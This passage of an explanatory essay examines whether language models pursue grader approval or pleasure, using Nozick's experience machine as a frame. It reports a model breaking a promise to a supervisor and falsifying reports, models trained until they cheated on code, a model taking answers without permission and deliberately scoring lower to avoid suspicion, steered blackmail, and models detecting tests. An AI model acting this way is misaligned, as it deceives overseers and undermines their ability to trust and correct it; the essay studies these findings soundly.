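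*R*(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − *R*(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

A model that uses double quotation marks out of habit will do so in both copies, so the difference is zero. The difference is negative if the model serves users and positive if it follows the grader.

The researchers first tried the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the method unconfirmed on those tasks.

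They then tested four saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. How the copies weighed users, leadership and a fictional European law against each other changed much less, so the later copies had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

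In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Point in o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
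|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its responses to the documents showed that it would usually keep its promise if it thought the grader wanted honesty. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

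Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained with rewards until they cheated on programming tasks. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the cheating versions seem to have acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

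This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can lead a language model to pursue its grader's approval. Misunderstanding, habit and instructions do not explain the results well. But the evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the test cannot show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

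The late copy of o3 also expected to get approval by finishing the task. It is closer to a student who writes whatever the examiner likes than to a person who enters Nozick's tank. Turner's standard for a reward optimizer requires a choice between more reward and a finished task, and nobody gave o3 that choice.

Tests of other recent models have found signs of the same tendency, and Højmark and colleagues collect several of these findings. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader. In June 2026, the testing group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any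 other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

These findings don't establish what goals the models had. The Mythos model gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion. A reward-seeking model might do this if it expected to lose more by being detected, but a model with some other goal might do it too.

Reward hacking may also depend on something like an emotional state. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model hacked its reward and resorted to blackmail more often. So a model may cheat more when it represents its situation as desperate, even if it has no particular interest in reward.

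### Pleasure against points

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give up points in a simple game to avoid pain or gain pleasure. In some versions, the option with the most points came with a stated amount of pain. In others, an option with fewer points came with a stated amount of pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each made at least one trade-off, in which most of their answers switched away from the most points once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain however mild it was.

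These models received only the words for pleasure and pain, not the feelings. Their training text included many accounts of people avoiding agony, so they could have produced the same answers by imitation. The game also differs from Nozick's case because points are only a score, so neither option achieves anything in the world.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tries to reduce the role of imitation by using consequences that an AI system might care about for itself, such as shutdown, more oversight or free time. The researchers varied how severe or generous these were and looked for a point where each model changed its choice. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence and found a meaningfully coherent preference in only 5 of the 48 combinations.

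In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung let models move around a virtual environment and choose what to read about, then attached costs and rewards to the options. The models' behaviour often matched their stated preferences. But their answers to a well-being questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded it in ways that should not have mattered. People's answers can also depend on wording, as the surveys about Nozick's machine show, so this does not prove that the models have no preferences, but asking a question in only one way is not enough to establish what they are.

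The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study of 56 models, includes a search for inputs, called "euphorics", that models would choose over almost anything else. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Gioino's *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026) reports a further experiment in which models chose repeatedly among several options and came to mostly pick the one that delivered a euphoric.

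A model that picks the euphoric text is not necessarily choosing pleasure over reality, though the choice resembles plugging into the experience machine, or Olds and Milner's rats pressing the lever. The text for one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight, fresh bread, laughing friends and a loved one's hand. A model may pick that text because it judges that real friends and a real loved one are good to have.

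The search method is another reason for caution. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino that they optimized only the model's answer to "what do you prefer, A or B". Such a search could find quirks in how a model answers those questions, much as a trained agent finds quirks in its reward. But the euphorics also raised the models' reports of their own well-being and made their other writing more cheerful, which a quirk in one kind of question would not explain.

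Williams argues that current experiments do not adequately separate something that works like pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In the Center's main comparisons, researchers showed a model two transcripts labelled to suggest that it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it happier. The model could answer by judging which conversation went better, or by working out what a helpful assistant would feel.

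Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which avoids one weakness of hypothetical questions. The models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Some models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers randomized the order and corrected for this bias. The experiments show that researchers can give models choices with consequences, but none of the options was a simulated success.

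### Asking models about the experience machine

When people ask language models directly whether they would plug into Nozick's machine, the models answer no. *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?*, a web page from the company Opper, records that six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, all answered no when asked whether to plug in for life to maximize "your own well-being". Five older models also answered no in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test posted on a forum.

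All eleven models refused, but the sample is too small to show that models refuse more often than the people surveyed. If each model had a 16% chance of accepting, as Weijers's students did, there would still be about a 15% chance that all eleven would refuse.

The models may also be repeating what they have read. Three of the six in Opper's test mentioned Nozick by name. GPT-5.5 said, as many ethics textbooks do, that his case "shows" that well-being requires more than pleasurable experiences. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave two of Nozick's three reasons in their original order and explained what human well-being depends on, although the question was about the model's own. Shi and Haupt's *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* compared seven language models with 277 professional philosophers and found that the models systematically understated how much philosophers disagree. So we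 expect models to agree on the textbook answer whatever their own dispositions are.

A model may not know its own dispositions either. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked four leading models for their favourite animal, ten times each, and 37 of the 40 answers were "octopus". But the models were wrong about how they would answer if he asked his questions in a different order. If a model can wrongly predict how it would answer a question about animals, its statement that it would refuse the experience machine is weak evidence of what it would do.

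A model may also recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference and the users' preference in the prompt, one model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 likewise treated the contrast as a test and sided with users. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead. A reward-seeking model could similarly refuse Nozick's machine because that answer earns approval.

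No controlled study seems to have offered a language model the experience machine as a real choice. A researcher could ask an agent to repair a faulty program that people use. The agent could choose to work on the real program, with a fair chance of failure, or on a perfect copy, where success is certain and earns a higher score but nobody will use the result. The higher score avoids the freebie problem. The prompt should not mention pleasure or the experience machine, and the order of the options should vary. Some agents should start on the copy and have to ask to leave, as in the reversed scenario.

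The hardest part would be getting the agent to believe that the two programs differ. Developers often train and test models in simulated settings, so an agent might reasonably suspect that the "real" program was another copy. It would then have little reason to give up the higher score, even if it cared about the people who use the program.
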